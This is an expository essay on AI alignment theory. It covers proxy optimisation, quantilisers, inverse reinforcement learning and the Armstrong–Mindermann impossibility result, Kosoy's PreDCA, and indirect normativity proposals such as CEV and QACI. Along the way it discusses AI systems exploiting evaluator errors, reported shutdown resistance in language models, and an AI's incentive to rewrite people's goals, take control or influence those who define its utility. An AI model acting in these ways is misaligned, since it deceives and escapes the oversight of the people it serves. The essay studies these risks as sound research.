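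The AI only has to find an input for which the evaluator gives the wrong answer. This differs from tampering with a camera, because the evaluator can be a mathematical function that the AI never touches. Turner thinks the same problem would arise even with goals as simple as making diamonds or petting dogs, so it doesn't come from the complexity of human values. A rule that gives suspicious plans a very low score doesn't solve the problem, because the rule becomes part of the evaluator and has errors of its own.

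Turner concludes that we shouldn't design AIs to maximise over all plans, and regards the problem as a product of that design, not an unavoidable difficulty of alignment. This seems right about proxies, but it isn't an objection to maximisation in general, because a search can't exploit errors in an evaluator that has none. Shannon's chess program never counts another position as a win, because its test for a win is exact. With the exact human utility function and accurate predictions, the designer could maximise safely too. Under Turner's alternative, the designer would still need to specify what makes the second boy value hard work itself.

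### Stopping early or changing the proxy

In the logarithm example, if *c* starts at 2, the designer would get a perfect result by stopping the machine at *c* = 1. Neth calls this approach "chill optimization". The designer optimises the best proxy available, stops as soon as things start getting worse, and then looks for a better proxy.

Stopping early requires much less than knowing the true function, but someone still has to notice that things are getting worse. Harm can take years to appear and can have causes unrelated to the AI. The AI also has to let people switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it's unclear how much of this is role-play. Stopping early is even harder with an exhaustive search, because the machine compares every option before it acts. It doesn't carry out mild versions of its plan before the extreme one, so the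 designer may get no warning.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a changing proxy can do better than a fixed one. At regular intervals, people give the robot a new proxy containing the attributes they care about most and least at the margin, and the robot keeps everything else fixed. Suppose the three quantities start at *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 2. Given a proxy for *a* and *c*, the robot moves both to 1.25. Given a proxy for *b* and *c* next, it moves both to 0.875. True utility rises from −0.69 to −0.25 and then to −0.04. Under the assumptions of the proof, continuing in this way leads to the best possible state.

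As Neth points out, the method assumes that people can measure every attribute and know how much each one matters in every state. People who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Keeping the omitted attributes fixed raises a similar problem, because the robot has to know what they are. Without such assumptions, the guarantees become very weak. If the robot might destroy a large amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest policy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to switch the robot off immediately.

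### Choosing at random from the good plans

Another response is to avoid the very highest scores. A satisficer accepts any plan above some threshold, but one way to get above the threshold is to build a second AI that maximises. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, tries to avoid this. It works like this:

1. Start with a base distribution, a set of actions with a probability for each, such as the probability that a person would take it.
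2. Rank the actions by expected utility according to the proxy.
3. Keep the top fraction *q* of the distribution, such as the top 1%.
4. Pick an action at random from that fraction, in proportion to the original probabilities.

If no action has a negative hidden cost, then

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base distribution

This is because step 3 makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. Suppose a person might choose any of a million plans with equal probability, and one of them has a hidden flaw that would kill a million people. Choosing at random would kill one person on average. If the flawed plan has the highest score, a maximiser will always choose it. A quantiliser that uses the top 1% picks at random from 10,000 plans, so it would kill 100 people on average. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum post, stresses Taylor's result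 that quantilising is the best anyone can do if all they know about the hidden harm is that its average under the base distribution is limited.

The training penalty in *Catastrophic Goodhart* doesn't provide this protection, because it limits an average. An AI could raise the probability of one disastrous action from one in a billion to one in a hundred, making it ten million times as likely, with a divergence of only about 0.15. A quantiliser that uses the top 1% could make that action at most 100 times as likely.

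This safety sacrifices most of the benefit of a powerful search. Choosing from the top 1% is roughly as good as letting a person make a hundred attempts and keeping the best. If only one human plan in a trillion would cure some disease, the quantiliser needs a *q* of about one in a trillion to have a good chance of finding it, and the limit on expected harm is then a trillion times the expected harm under the human base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly argues that using quantilisers with AI models that imitate people adds little optimisation, could greatly increase harm, and would probably be less useful than using a bigger model. Replacing the human base distribution with the actions of very capable agents would make the samples riskier, and some might come from a deceptive agent.

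MIRI also notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. If an AI chooses from the top 10% six times in a row, each action becomes at most ten times as likely, but a particular sequence of six can become a million times as likely. A designer could instead quantilise once over complete policies, but would then need a base distribution of policies that are safe on average. Unlimited computation would let the AI rank the actions in any base distribution, but it wouldn't make that distribution safe.

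### Staying uncertain about the function

The designer could also give the machine several candidate functions, with a probability for each, and have it maximise the average. This can produce the right choice even when every candidate is wrong. Suppose one candidate leaves out *a*, another leaves out *b* and a third leaves out *c*, and the machine considers them equally likely. The average is two-thirds of the true function, so the machine chooses one unit of each, as it would with the true function.

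Suppose instead that the machine assigns 99% probability to the candidate that omits *c* and 1% to the true function. It then maximizes the average, ln *a* + ln *b* + 0.01 ln *c*, by reducing *c* to about 0.015. True utility is −3.40, only slightly better than the −3.80 in the table, so having the true function on the list helps little if the machine assigns it a very low probability.

A more cautious machine could judge each plan by the lowest score any candidate gives it. This would protect *c* in this case, but with a long enough list of candidates, almost any plan would score badly on at least one, and the machine might do nothing useful. No method of combining the candidates helps if they all leave out the same thing. Neth makes this point about sets of proxies. It's a serious problem when one designer writes the whole list, because whatever the designer overlooks will be missing from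 every function on it.

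## Could it be inferred from a complete record of human behaviour?

A designer who can't list everything people value could have the machine infer it from what people do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The program observes behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, which scores each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program is given the reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Adding up the rewards over a history gives that history a utility, so a designer who recovered a person's reward function would also have a utility function.

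Real records of behaviour are short and patchy, so a failure to infer what someone wants might only be due to missing data. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rules out this explanation in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The solver has unlimited computation and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find a sensible account, even a rough one, of what that human wants.

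The table would need more than 10^30 rows even for a human who makes just 100 yes-or-no observations. It contains the human's answer to every question and choice in every emergency, so no data about behaviour are missing. Christiano considered the problem wide open even with this table.

### A perfect prediction is only an imitation

With a complete table of a human's behaviour, predicting the human is trivial. But a machine that acts on its predictions does what the human would have done, including the mistakes. Given the table of a weak chess player, it will play weak chess however powerful the computer is. To play better, it needs the information that the player wants to win and that leaving the queen undefended was a mistake. A model of the player's mistakes determines which behaviour the machine should keep or drop, so Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".

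Two models can match the record of human behaviour perfectly and still disagree about which actions were mistakes, so machine learning's usual method of making a model more accurate can't decide between them. Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. He doesn't expect a principled shortcut either, because the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which isn't what the designer wants.

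### What behaviour reveals when the planner is known

A planner is the procedure that turns a person's goals into behaviour, biases and lapses included. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes a planner from the start. The simplest choice is a perfectly rational one. A popular alternative, Boltzmann rationality, has people choose better actions more often:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × R(*a*))

R(*a*) is the reward for action *a*, and β measures how reliably the person picks actions with higher rewards. If the rewards of two actions differ by 1, the person takes the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3.

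Under this assumption, an observer can learn from people's mistakes. If a commuter with a β of 1 takes the train nine times out of ten and the bus otherwise, the train must be worth about 2.2 more than the bus, because ln 9 is about 2.2. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still finding out what is good for them. If an observer knows only that the learner's average loss, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee accurate values for the others. Such a commuter ends up taking the train almost every day whether the bus is slightly worse or unbearable. If the learner instead settles into Boltzmann rationality, the observer can estimate all the rewards from how often each action occurs.

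A complete record also includes choices between gambles. If a perfectly rational commuter is indifferent between taking the bus and a coin flip that decides whether they take the train or walk, the value of the bus is exactly halfway between the values of the train and walking.

Behaviour that unfolds over time leaves a further ambiguity, even with a known planner and endless data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a "potential", a number attached to each situation. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward function that fits a given policy under a planner closely related to Boltzmann rationality. Without its time labels, it reads

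r(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*) + ν(*s*) − γ E[ν(*s′*)]

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in situation *s*, *s′* is the situation that follows, and γ is the weight of the next step compared with the present one. The potential ν can be any function that is zero at the end.

Suppose the commuter begins and ends each day at home. We could add 5 points for boarding the morning train to the office and subtract 5 for going home from the office. The day's total would stay the same, and so would the commuter's behaviour. But if the railway sent the morning train to the beach instead, the 5 points for boarding would no longer be cancelled, and an AI that used this reward function might send the commuter to the beach for no reason.

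*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit to very general sets of situations and actions, and adds that behaviour does not determine the rewards in situations the person never enters. Beliefs pose a similar problem, since according to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), an agent's actions only partly reveal its model of the world.

Evidence from varied environments helps with much of this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that data from environments that work differently enough can yield a reward function that transfers to new ones, even if the data don't fully determine it. The lookup table covers every environment the human could observe, so a designer who knew the planner would have a good chance of inferring such a function.

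### When nobody knows the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the designer has to infer the planner as well. The peer-reviewed version, by Mindermann and Armstrong, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2018. They assume that the AI already knows the human's whole policy π and how the environment works, so further observation can't teach it anything. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (*p*, R) is compatible with the human if

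*p*(R) = π

Their first theorem shows that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns the observed policy π whatever reward function it receives. The record alone therefore rules out no goals.

An AI in this position can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how much less reward the AI's policy earns than the best policy would. Whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function consistent with the record gives it at least half the largest regret possible under any policy and any reward function.

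Consider a dieter who has lunch in a canteen that offers cake and salad, and who always takes the cake. To keep the numbers small, suppose he values either cake or salad. There are four possible planners: pick what he values, pick the opposite, always pick cake and always pick salad. That makes eight pairs, of which four fit the record:

- he values cake and picks what he values
- he values salad and picks the opposite
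- he values cake and would pick cake anyway
- he values salad and would pick cake anyway

He values cake in two of the four and salad in the other two. An AI that initially considered all eight pairs equally likely would be exactly as uncertain about his goal after observing a lifetime of his lunches as before.

A complete record of human behaviour can't show how much of a choice comes from value and how much from temptation. Suppose a dieter eats cake instead of salad. Most people would guess that he wants to eat salad and gives in to temptation. Salad might be worth 3 to him and cake 1, with the sight of cake adding 4 to its pull. He then compares 5 with 3 and takes the cake. A rational man who values cake at 5 and salad at 3 would make the same choice.

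| Planner | What he values | What an AI serving him would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Cake | Supply the best cake it can |
| Anti-rational, always picks the worst option | Salad | Supply salad, and reverse his other choices too |
| Ignores goals and always takes cake | Anything, or nothing | Depends entirely on which goal it assumes; if none, every plan is equally good |
| Biased towards whatever is in front of him | Salad | Supply salad and keep the cake out of sight |

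The anti-rational reading is harmless when applied to a choice of lunch, but it becomes monstrous when applied to a whole life. People run from fires and feed their children, so an AI that assumed they were anti-rational would conclude that they want to burn and want their children to starve.

More data would not settle the matter. Suppose the dieter chooses salad whenever he orders a day ahead. This suggests that cake tempts him at the counter, but a rational planner would make the same choices if his reward function valued cake at the counter and salad in advance orders. Some people do have preferences like that.

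### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

A scientist would object that some of these explanations are contrived, and would prefer the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann take this reply seriously, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Their main result is that the contrived pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. They construct three:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything
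- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else

The proof has two steps. First, applying any compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do this is short. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Second, short instructions also turn the policy into each of the three contrived pairs, so these pairs are at most slightly longer than the policy. If the policy takes a billion bits and the instructions take at most 1,000 bits in each direction, every compatible pair needs at least 999,999,000 bits, and none of the contrived pairs needs more than 1,000,001,000.

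A similar trick reverses the person's goals. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then does what *p* would do. Then

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R) = π

If the true pair is (*p*, R), the pair (−*p*, −R) fits the behaviour equally well and is only two minus signs longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

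Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the contrived ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong pairs. If the true pair needed only 100 extra bits, the universal prior would give it 2^(−100) of their weight. Their main argument is that the true pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choices are rational in some gambles. A correct account of human error would then contain many details that don't follow from the policy.

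This part of the argument is less certain, since disagreement about what counts as an error may only show that some people are wrong. But the conclusion depends little on it, because even if the true pair were as short as the contrived ones, its own negative would be equally short.

Armstrong and Mindermann examine several ways to repair the simplicity rule. A designer could choose a programming language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but would have to know the true pair to do so. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the first contrived planner needs little more time than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because a contrived pair can satisfy this by using one trick in some situations and another in the rest. A halting oracle could find the shortest compatible pair, but the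 designer would have no reason to trust the reward function in that pair.

### A part labelled "utility function"

Christiano had made much the same point informally in an online exchange with a critic, who thought that the easy goal inference problem was in fact easy and might take about 100 lines of mathematics. In the critic's proposal, the designer would write down a general form for an agent, with a world model and a utility function, and use unlimited inference to fit both to the perfect data. The designer would then extract the utility function and give it to a more capable agent.

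Christiano agreed that this would yield an excellent predictor of human behaviour, but saw no reason why the part labelled "utility function" should contain what the human values. The search rewards accurate prediction, and a brain may not divide neatly into goals and everything else. The fitted utility function might use a complete model of the human, hidden elsewhere in the program, to give 1 point for whatever action the human was about to take. Such a model can fit the data perfectly, whereas one that treats the human as a flawless maximiser is wrong whenever the human makes a mistake. Better data therefore favour the first model more strongly, even though it is useless for finding out what the human values.

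The critic wrote out the equations and conceded that the parts could substitute for each other. For example, the utility could be 1 for everything, with all the detail in the world model. He proposed training the world model separately, on data in which nobody acts, and limiting it to roughly the complexity of the human cortex. He suggested an experiment in which a program watches experts play Atari games, infers that they want a high score, and then outplays them.

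Christiano accepted that this could do better than plain imitation. He thought it would work by relying on the simplicity of the score and giving the data less weight, so the program could treat some of the experts' moves as mistakes. But an Atari score is a number on the screen, and human values are much harder to find. The critic later suggested that the approach, if pursued fully, seems to require reverse-engineering the brain. That supports Christiano's side on the original question, since 100 lines of general mathematics would not be enough, but it leaves open whether a more detailed theory of the brain would be.

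### Adding assumptions about mistakes

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative, because the assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational and which goals are likely. A few of them, together with enough data, might determine the rest. For the dieter, it might be enough to assume that people choose better when the food is out of sight.

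This is the right response to the theorem, which shows only that the designer has to assume something. The assumptions could be far shorter than a list of everything people value. But the record can't confirm them, and a plausible rule can be wrong in particular cases, such as when someone orders salad in advance to impress a colleague but prefers cake.

A small error here could also give the AI a reason to manipulate people, because the complete policy includes what people would do after propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that such treatment leaves a person's true goals unchanged, but assigns a 1% probability to the person's true goal becoming whatever the AI instils. Leaving the person alone is worth 10. Instilling a very easy goal is worth 1,000 if the 1% possibility is correct and 2 otherwise, which gives an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 2, or about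 12. The AI therefore rewrites the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if a person is irrational, an AI that only wanted to serve the person's existing goals would also gain by taking control.

The AI might learn the biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier programs that inferred a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. They call a more ambitious attempt promising, which starts with a roughly Boltzmann-rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. A designer can also train a model of the planner on tasks where the goal is already known, for instance by asking people to score as many points as possible in a game and seeing how they fall short. To apply the results to the dieter, we would have to assume that he makes the same kinds of mistakes at lunch and that the players really were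 trying to score points.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that some biases are undetectable from choices alone. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with different unknown probabilities. A biased person perceives a real success as a success with probability *u*, and a real failure as a success with probability *v*. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

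ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ)

If *u* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.3, an option that succeeds half the time seems to succeed 60% of the time. The biased person behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose options really succeed that often. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which of the two they are watching. In the extreme case where *u* is 0 and *v* is 1, the person experiences every success as a failure, much like the anti-rational dieter.

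Confirmation bias is easier to detect. In the model, someone with this bias ignores more failures the more confident they are in an option. An observer who can interfere can test for this by making a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased person who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced failures can make the probability of misidentifying the person as small as the observer likes. They leave open whether an observer could detect the bias without interfering.

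A real advantage of the complete record is that the owner of Christiano's table wouldn't need to interfere with anyone, because the table already contains the response to every possible interference. But the test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that the person wants successes and chooses by a known rule, and that only two types of person are possible. The designer in version B would have to justify such assumptions for all of human life.

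Christiano grants that inverse reinforcement learning works for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act nearly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. A friendly AI in the thought experiment would have to make decisions like these better than people do.

### Asking the person

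The AI cannot learn what the dieter wants just by asking him. The table in Christiano's problem already contains the dieter's answer to every question, but an answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the AI needs a planner to interpret it. A rational cake lover might say that he wants to eat less cake to please his doctor, and an anti-rational man would say the opposite of what he wants.

Nobody takes the anti-rational reading of an ordinary conversation seriously. That people are usually sincere about their goals is one of the safest normative assumptions, and it would probably settle the dieter's case. The assumption is weaker for the decisions where a powerful AI would most need help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions changes people's answers, and that some people change their minds about a gamble after hearing an argument. If the table contains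 different answers after different arguments, the AI needs a rule for choosing between them.

One reader of Christiano's post suggested that when a preference is unclear, the AI should preserve the person's ability to act for themselves, even if this sometimes satisfies their preferences less well. This seems a sensible precaution, but it would require defining that ability and finding a way to test when a preference is unclear.

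### Reading the goal from a person's program

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and examining their brains may reveal those reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want to win his money, using an algorithm that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, using an algorithm that estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read her algorithm could tell which goal she has, provided they knew which parts of it represented the cards and Bob. In a human brain, finding those parts is a form of ontology identification.

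Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has proposed general methods for reading a goal from an agent's program. She argues that if we met intelligent aliens who cooperated fully, enough people studying them for enough generations would come to understand their values. Solomonoff induction formalized the discovery of physical laws, and she expects that someone can do the same for the discovery of values. The alien example makes her claim plausible, but human investigators would rely on shared assumptions about minds, and those assumptions are what the designer needs to write down.

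In one of her examples, an agent mistakenly trusts homeopathy and takes a homeopathic pill when it has no time to think. Given time, it realises that the result of a controlled experiment is evidence about which pill works, and takes whichever pill did better in it. The two choices together suggest that the agent wants to get well, so an AI that knows homeopathy doesn't work would give it the conventional pill. This approach relies on the record including what people would do after thinking for longer, so it can't help with the dieter if he takes the cake however long he thinks.

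Kosoy's later work measures how well an agent's program serves a candidate utility function. The method compares the agent's policy with random policies and gives each function U the weight

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well on U as the agent's policy)

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U. A function has to be simple, and the agent has to be unusually good at satisfying it. If U takes 100 bits and only one random policy in 2^150 does as well as the agent, the weight is 2^50. The negative of the agent's real goal gets almost no credit, because nearly every random policy does at least as well on it as the agent does. The formula therefore breaks the tie between a goal and its opposite. It does so by assuming that agents are better than chance at getting what they want, which is a reasonable normative assumption.

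The method can also reject the function that gives 1 point for acting exactly as this person would and 0 for anything else. Suppose describing the person's policy takes 200 bits. If the method draws simpler policies more often, it draws this one with a probability of about 2^(−200), and the contrived function gets a weight of only about 1. But one reader pointed out that the result depends on how the method draws its random policies. If it flips a coin for each of 1,000 yes-or-no choices, an exact match has a probability of 2^(−1,000). The contrived function then gets a weight of about 2^800, far more than the real goal gets.

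The method must also assign lower probability to policies that need a lot of computation. On an unlimited computer, "find the policy that does best on U" is a program only slightly longer than U. Random simple programs would then match or beat the person fairly often, and the real goal would get little more weight than the contrived one. So the designer has to write a theory of agents with limited computing power, even though the designer's machine has no limit.

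Systematic biases remain a problem. A function that values both the dieter's health and his cake is slightly longer than one that values health alone, but his policy scores higher on it. Whether temptation counts as a bias or a value depends on the details of the formula. Kosoy suspects that an imperfectly rational agent's utility function will be somewhat ambiguous, and that an arbitrary choice or a cautious rule can probably deal with this. That may be true of small ambiguities, but the designer would want a proof before trusting the result to an exhaustive search.

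Her full proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), tells the AI whose program to read. It has four steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find the AI's precursors, the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing.
2. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because the hypothesis probably describes a simulation built to manipulate the AI.
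3. Decide which of the remaining precursors are human.
4. Pursue a combination of their utility functions, or in the thought experiment the single function they share.

Only people as they were before the AI could change them count as precursors, so the AI gains nothing by rewriting people's goals. This would remove the incentive to manipulate people that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The proposal relies on Kosoy's theory of which programs a universe is running. The theory is meant to let the AI find people without knowing in advance how its model represents them.

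Kosoy lists serious weaknesses. The definition of a precursor may contain conceptual holes, and she had no concrete plan for telling humans from other agents, which she thinks requires knowledge from outside computer science. Once the AI was confident that it had identified the right people and their goals, it would defer to them only as far as those goals required. Another researcher objected that her earlier plan, like Hibbard's, offers no way to check the inferred values against data. Kosoy suggested using a machine that answers mathematical questions to rank simple, fully specified scenarios by the inferred function, so that people could see whether the rankings made sense. She conceded that this would leave complicated scenarios untested.

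## Could it be defined by what simulated people would decide?

Every method of inferring values from behaviour needs a theory of people's mistakes. The designer can try to avoid writing one by letting people correct their own mistakes. The utility function is then whatever a person would settle on after thinking for as long as necessary, with all the help they want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of approach indirect normativity. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version, defining the utility of a possible world as how good someone would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. On an unlimited computer, the designer could run this process and use the result.

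### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known early proposal of this kind, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), is informal. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision without helping him. His volition is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The proposed AI would work out people's volitions from detailed models of their minds and act where those volitions agree.

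The AI has to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve is dangerous. His real motive is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow and believes never justifies killing. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, it isn't part of Fred's volition.

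Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if he weren't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. A hypercomputer would remove spread caused by calculations that are too long to run, but not spread caused by quantum randomness or missing facts, and it would not reduce muddle.

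The extrapolation is meant as a first step. Its output could be a different program that then replaces it, so the programmers don't have to get everything right, but they do have to start from something well defined. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a made-up word, "flongy". Asking how a flongier version of you would define the word is circular, because nobody can pick out that version without a definition. You can, however, ask how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, because those conditions don't depend on the answer.

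The essay doesn't contain such a starting program, and Yudkowsky says it describes what he wants, not how to do it. The designer in version B has an easier task in one respect, because with a single human utility function he doesn't have to combine billions of conflicting volitions. But he still has to define "knew more" and "thought faster" in terms a computer can use.

### Christiano's formal version

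Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to supply them. He didn't consider the result an adequate solution, but he believed it was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that it wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. In outline, the definition works like this:

1. Collect a large amount of data about one person's brain, such as brain scans.
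2. Use the universal prior to find the programs that best explain the data. These stand in for the person, because they return what the person would do in response to any experience. Call the result H.
3. Define a simulated environment, T, in which H sits at a computer with unlimited time and memory.
4. Let H work there for as long as H likes, and use H's final output to define the utility, U.
5. Build an AI that maximises U.

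None of these steps lists anything that people value. If H and T are exact mathematical objects, then so is U, even if nobody can calculate it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute.

The AI in this proposal imitates a person, which was not enough in the easy goal inference problem. But here it predicts what a weak chess player would conclude after studying chess for a thousand years with an unlimited computer, rather than copying the player's moves. Christiano's definition therefore needs no model of the player's mistakes, but it assumes that people in these conditions would find and correct their mistakes themselves.

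Christiano hoped that an AI on ordinary hardware could pursue U by reasoning about it. Without simulating H's reflection, such an AI could be confident that H would condemn torture. One reader thought it unsafe to rely on this claim and gave a counterexample. Suppose the designer gives the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, which is a string that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. Under the new definition, the AI must find the data that match the hash and then continue as before. U hasn't changed, but an ordinary AI could learn nothing about torture from the definition. An unlimited machine could recover the data by trying every possible file, so this objection doesn't affect version B.

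H could also accidentally start a program that never ends, in which case U might have no value. A limit of a million years on each program would prevent this, but Christiano wanted H to be able to run computations of any length. A reader suggested adding a command to T that consults a halting oracle, so that H could check whether an ordinary program would end before running it.

### Short intervals in the real world

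The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a plan from the alignment research group Orthogonal, replaces the simulated environment with a stretch of real life. Leake justifies the plan in *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, and Leake and Persson give most of the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*.

Someone stores a file, called the question, on a real computer. The definition uses the answer a person would have stored there later if the file had contained something else. The search for the file covers every possible universe and every pair of programs *f* and *g* of a certain kind. Program *f* splits the state of a world into the file and everything else. Program *g* combines a file of the same length with everything else. Running *f* and then *g* with a new file gives a world in which the question was different.

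Most pairs of programs would do something useless or bizarre, so each pair gets a weight that is roughly

simplicity of (*f*, *g*) × similarity of pasts / running time of *f* and *g*

The similarity of pasts measures how much history the altered world shares with the original one. A pair that changes only the file therefore counts for more than a pair that also changes Earth's history. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version, predicts that such functions would return garbage in most other worlds and expresses the hope that the successes would outweigh the noise.

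The first new question is a sentence in ordinary English, such as "return a good scoring of actions". Under the definition, the altered world runs forward until an answer appears, and the answer is interpreted as a mathematical function that gives each of the AI's possible actions a score between 0 and 1. The definition combines the scores from all the weighted possibilities, and the AI takes the action it expects to score best.

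Each answer must begin with a signature of 2^31 bits, about 270 megabytes, which a deliberately slow function computes from the question and the answer. The signature identifies the answer as a reply to that particular question. It is also meant to prevent *f* and *g* from generating a fake answer, since they would have to run the slow function themselves and would be given less weight for taking so long.

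Nobody expects a person to work out the human utility function in one short interval, but the answer can be an expression containing another question for the same person at the same starting moment. If each interval lasts a week, a chain of a thousand questions gives about 19 years of work. The person remembers nothing from the other weeks and has only the notes in the question file. The lack of memory should prevent the effects of long isolation, but a misleading note could spoil every later week.

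### A civilisation with more time

A later proposal, the counterfactual civilisation simulation, began as an answer to an exercise much like version B. The exercise also grants perfect knowledge of the laws of physics and the current state of the world. The designer gathers some careful researchers, along with laboratories and farms, in an area called the vessel. A flag marks the area, and its chromium and zirconium tiles form a pattern that could encode all of Wikipedia. The computer finds the flag in its model of the world, copies the vessel onto a simulated Earth of about two billion years ago, when the air already held enough oxygen, and runs the simulated solar system forward.

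The researchers and their descendants have as long as they need to build a careful civilisation and work out how to make a friendly AI. They then return their answer in a second flagged vessel. If a hundred years pass without enough radio signals leaving the atmosphere, the simulation stops and reports an error, since the civilisation may have died out. An unfriendly AI could send the same signals, so this check would detect extinction more reliably than a takeover.

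The designer has to define the flag in terms of physics. In the proposal, a neutron is a point with exactly two down quarks, one up quark and no other quarks within a neutron's radius. Similar rules define atoms, then the density of each element, then a score for how far a region is from being the right kind of tile. In the first version of the score, too much of one element could cancel out too little of another, so a badly wrong tile could have received a perfect score, and the hypercomputer would have returned whatever the faulty formula picked out. The author noticed the error seven hours after posting the formula.

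| | Christiano's version | QACI | Civilisation simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reflects | One person and anyone they create | A person, in many separate intervals | Chosen researchers and their descendants |
| How the definition finds them | Brain data and the universal prior | A file, in every possible universe | A flag, in an exact model of our universe |
| Time available | Unlimited | One short interval per question | Billions of years if necessary |
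| Output | A utility | A score for each action | Any message, such as the code for a friendly AI |

The civilisation proposal is presented as safer than QACI but harder to carry out. That seems right if the designer already knows physics exactly. But version B provides only unlimited computation. A designer who had to learn the laws of physics from data would probably use Solomonoff induction, and would then have to trust the universal prior after all.

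### Could the AI influence the answer?

In Christiano's version, H's final output is a single number, and the AI's goal is to maximize it. The AI can't directly change the result of a calculation. But H could simulate worlds that contain the AI and base the number on what the AI does there. The simulated AI runs the same program as the real one and makes the same decisions, so the real AI can get a high number by behaving well.

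When Christiano presented the idea on a forum, a reader objected that the AI could use the same connection to make H choose a definition of utility that is easy to satisfy, and came to think this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another reader replied that the people in the simulation don't have to listen to the AI. Their program should take no input and shouldn't run the AI, or any other dangerous AI, inside it. The AI is supposed to affect its final score, but not the people who decide how to calculate it.

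It may be hard to keep the simulated people isolated from the AI. They might want to predict how the AI would act under several possible definitions before choosing one, and a prediction gives the AI a way to influence them. Christiano argued that they could wait until they knew how to do this safely. That is plausible for people with unlimited time, but it makes the proposal's safety depend on their judgment.

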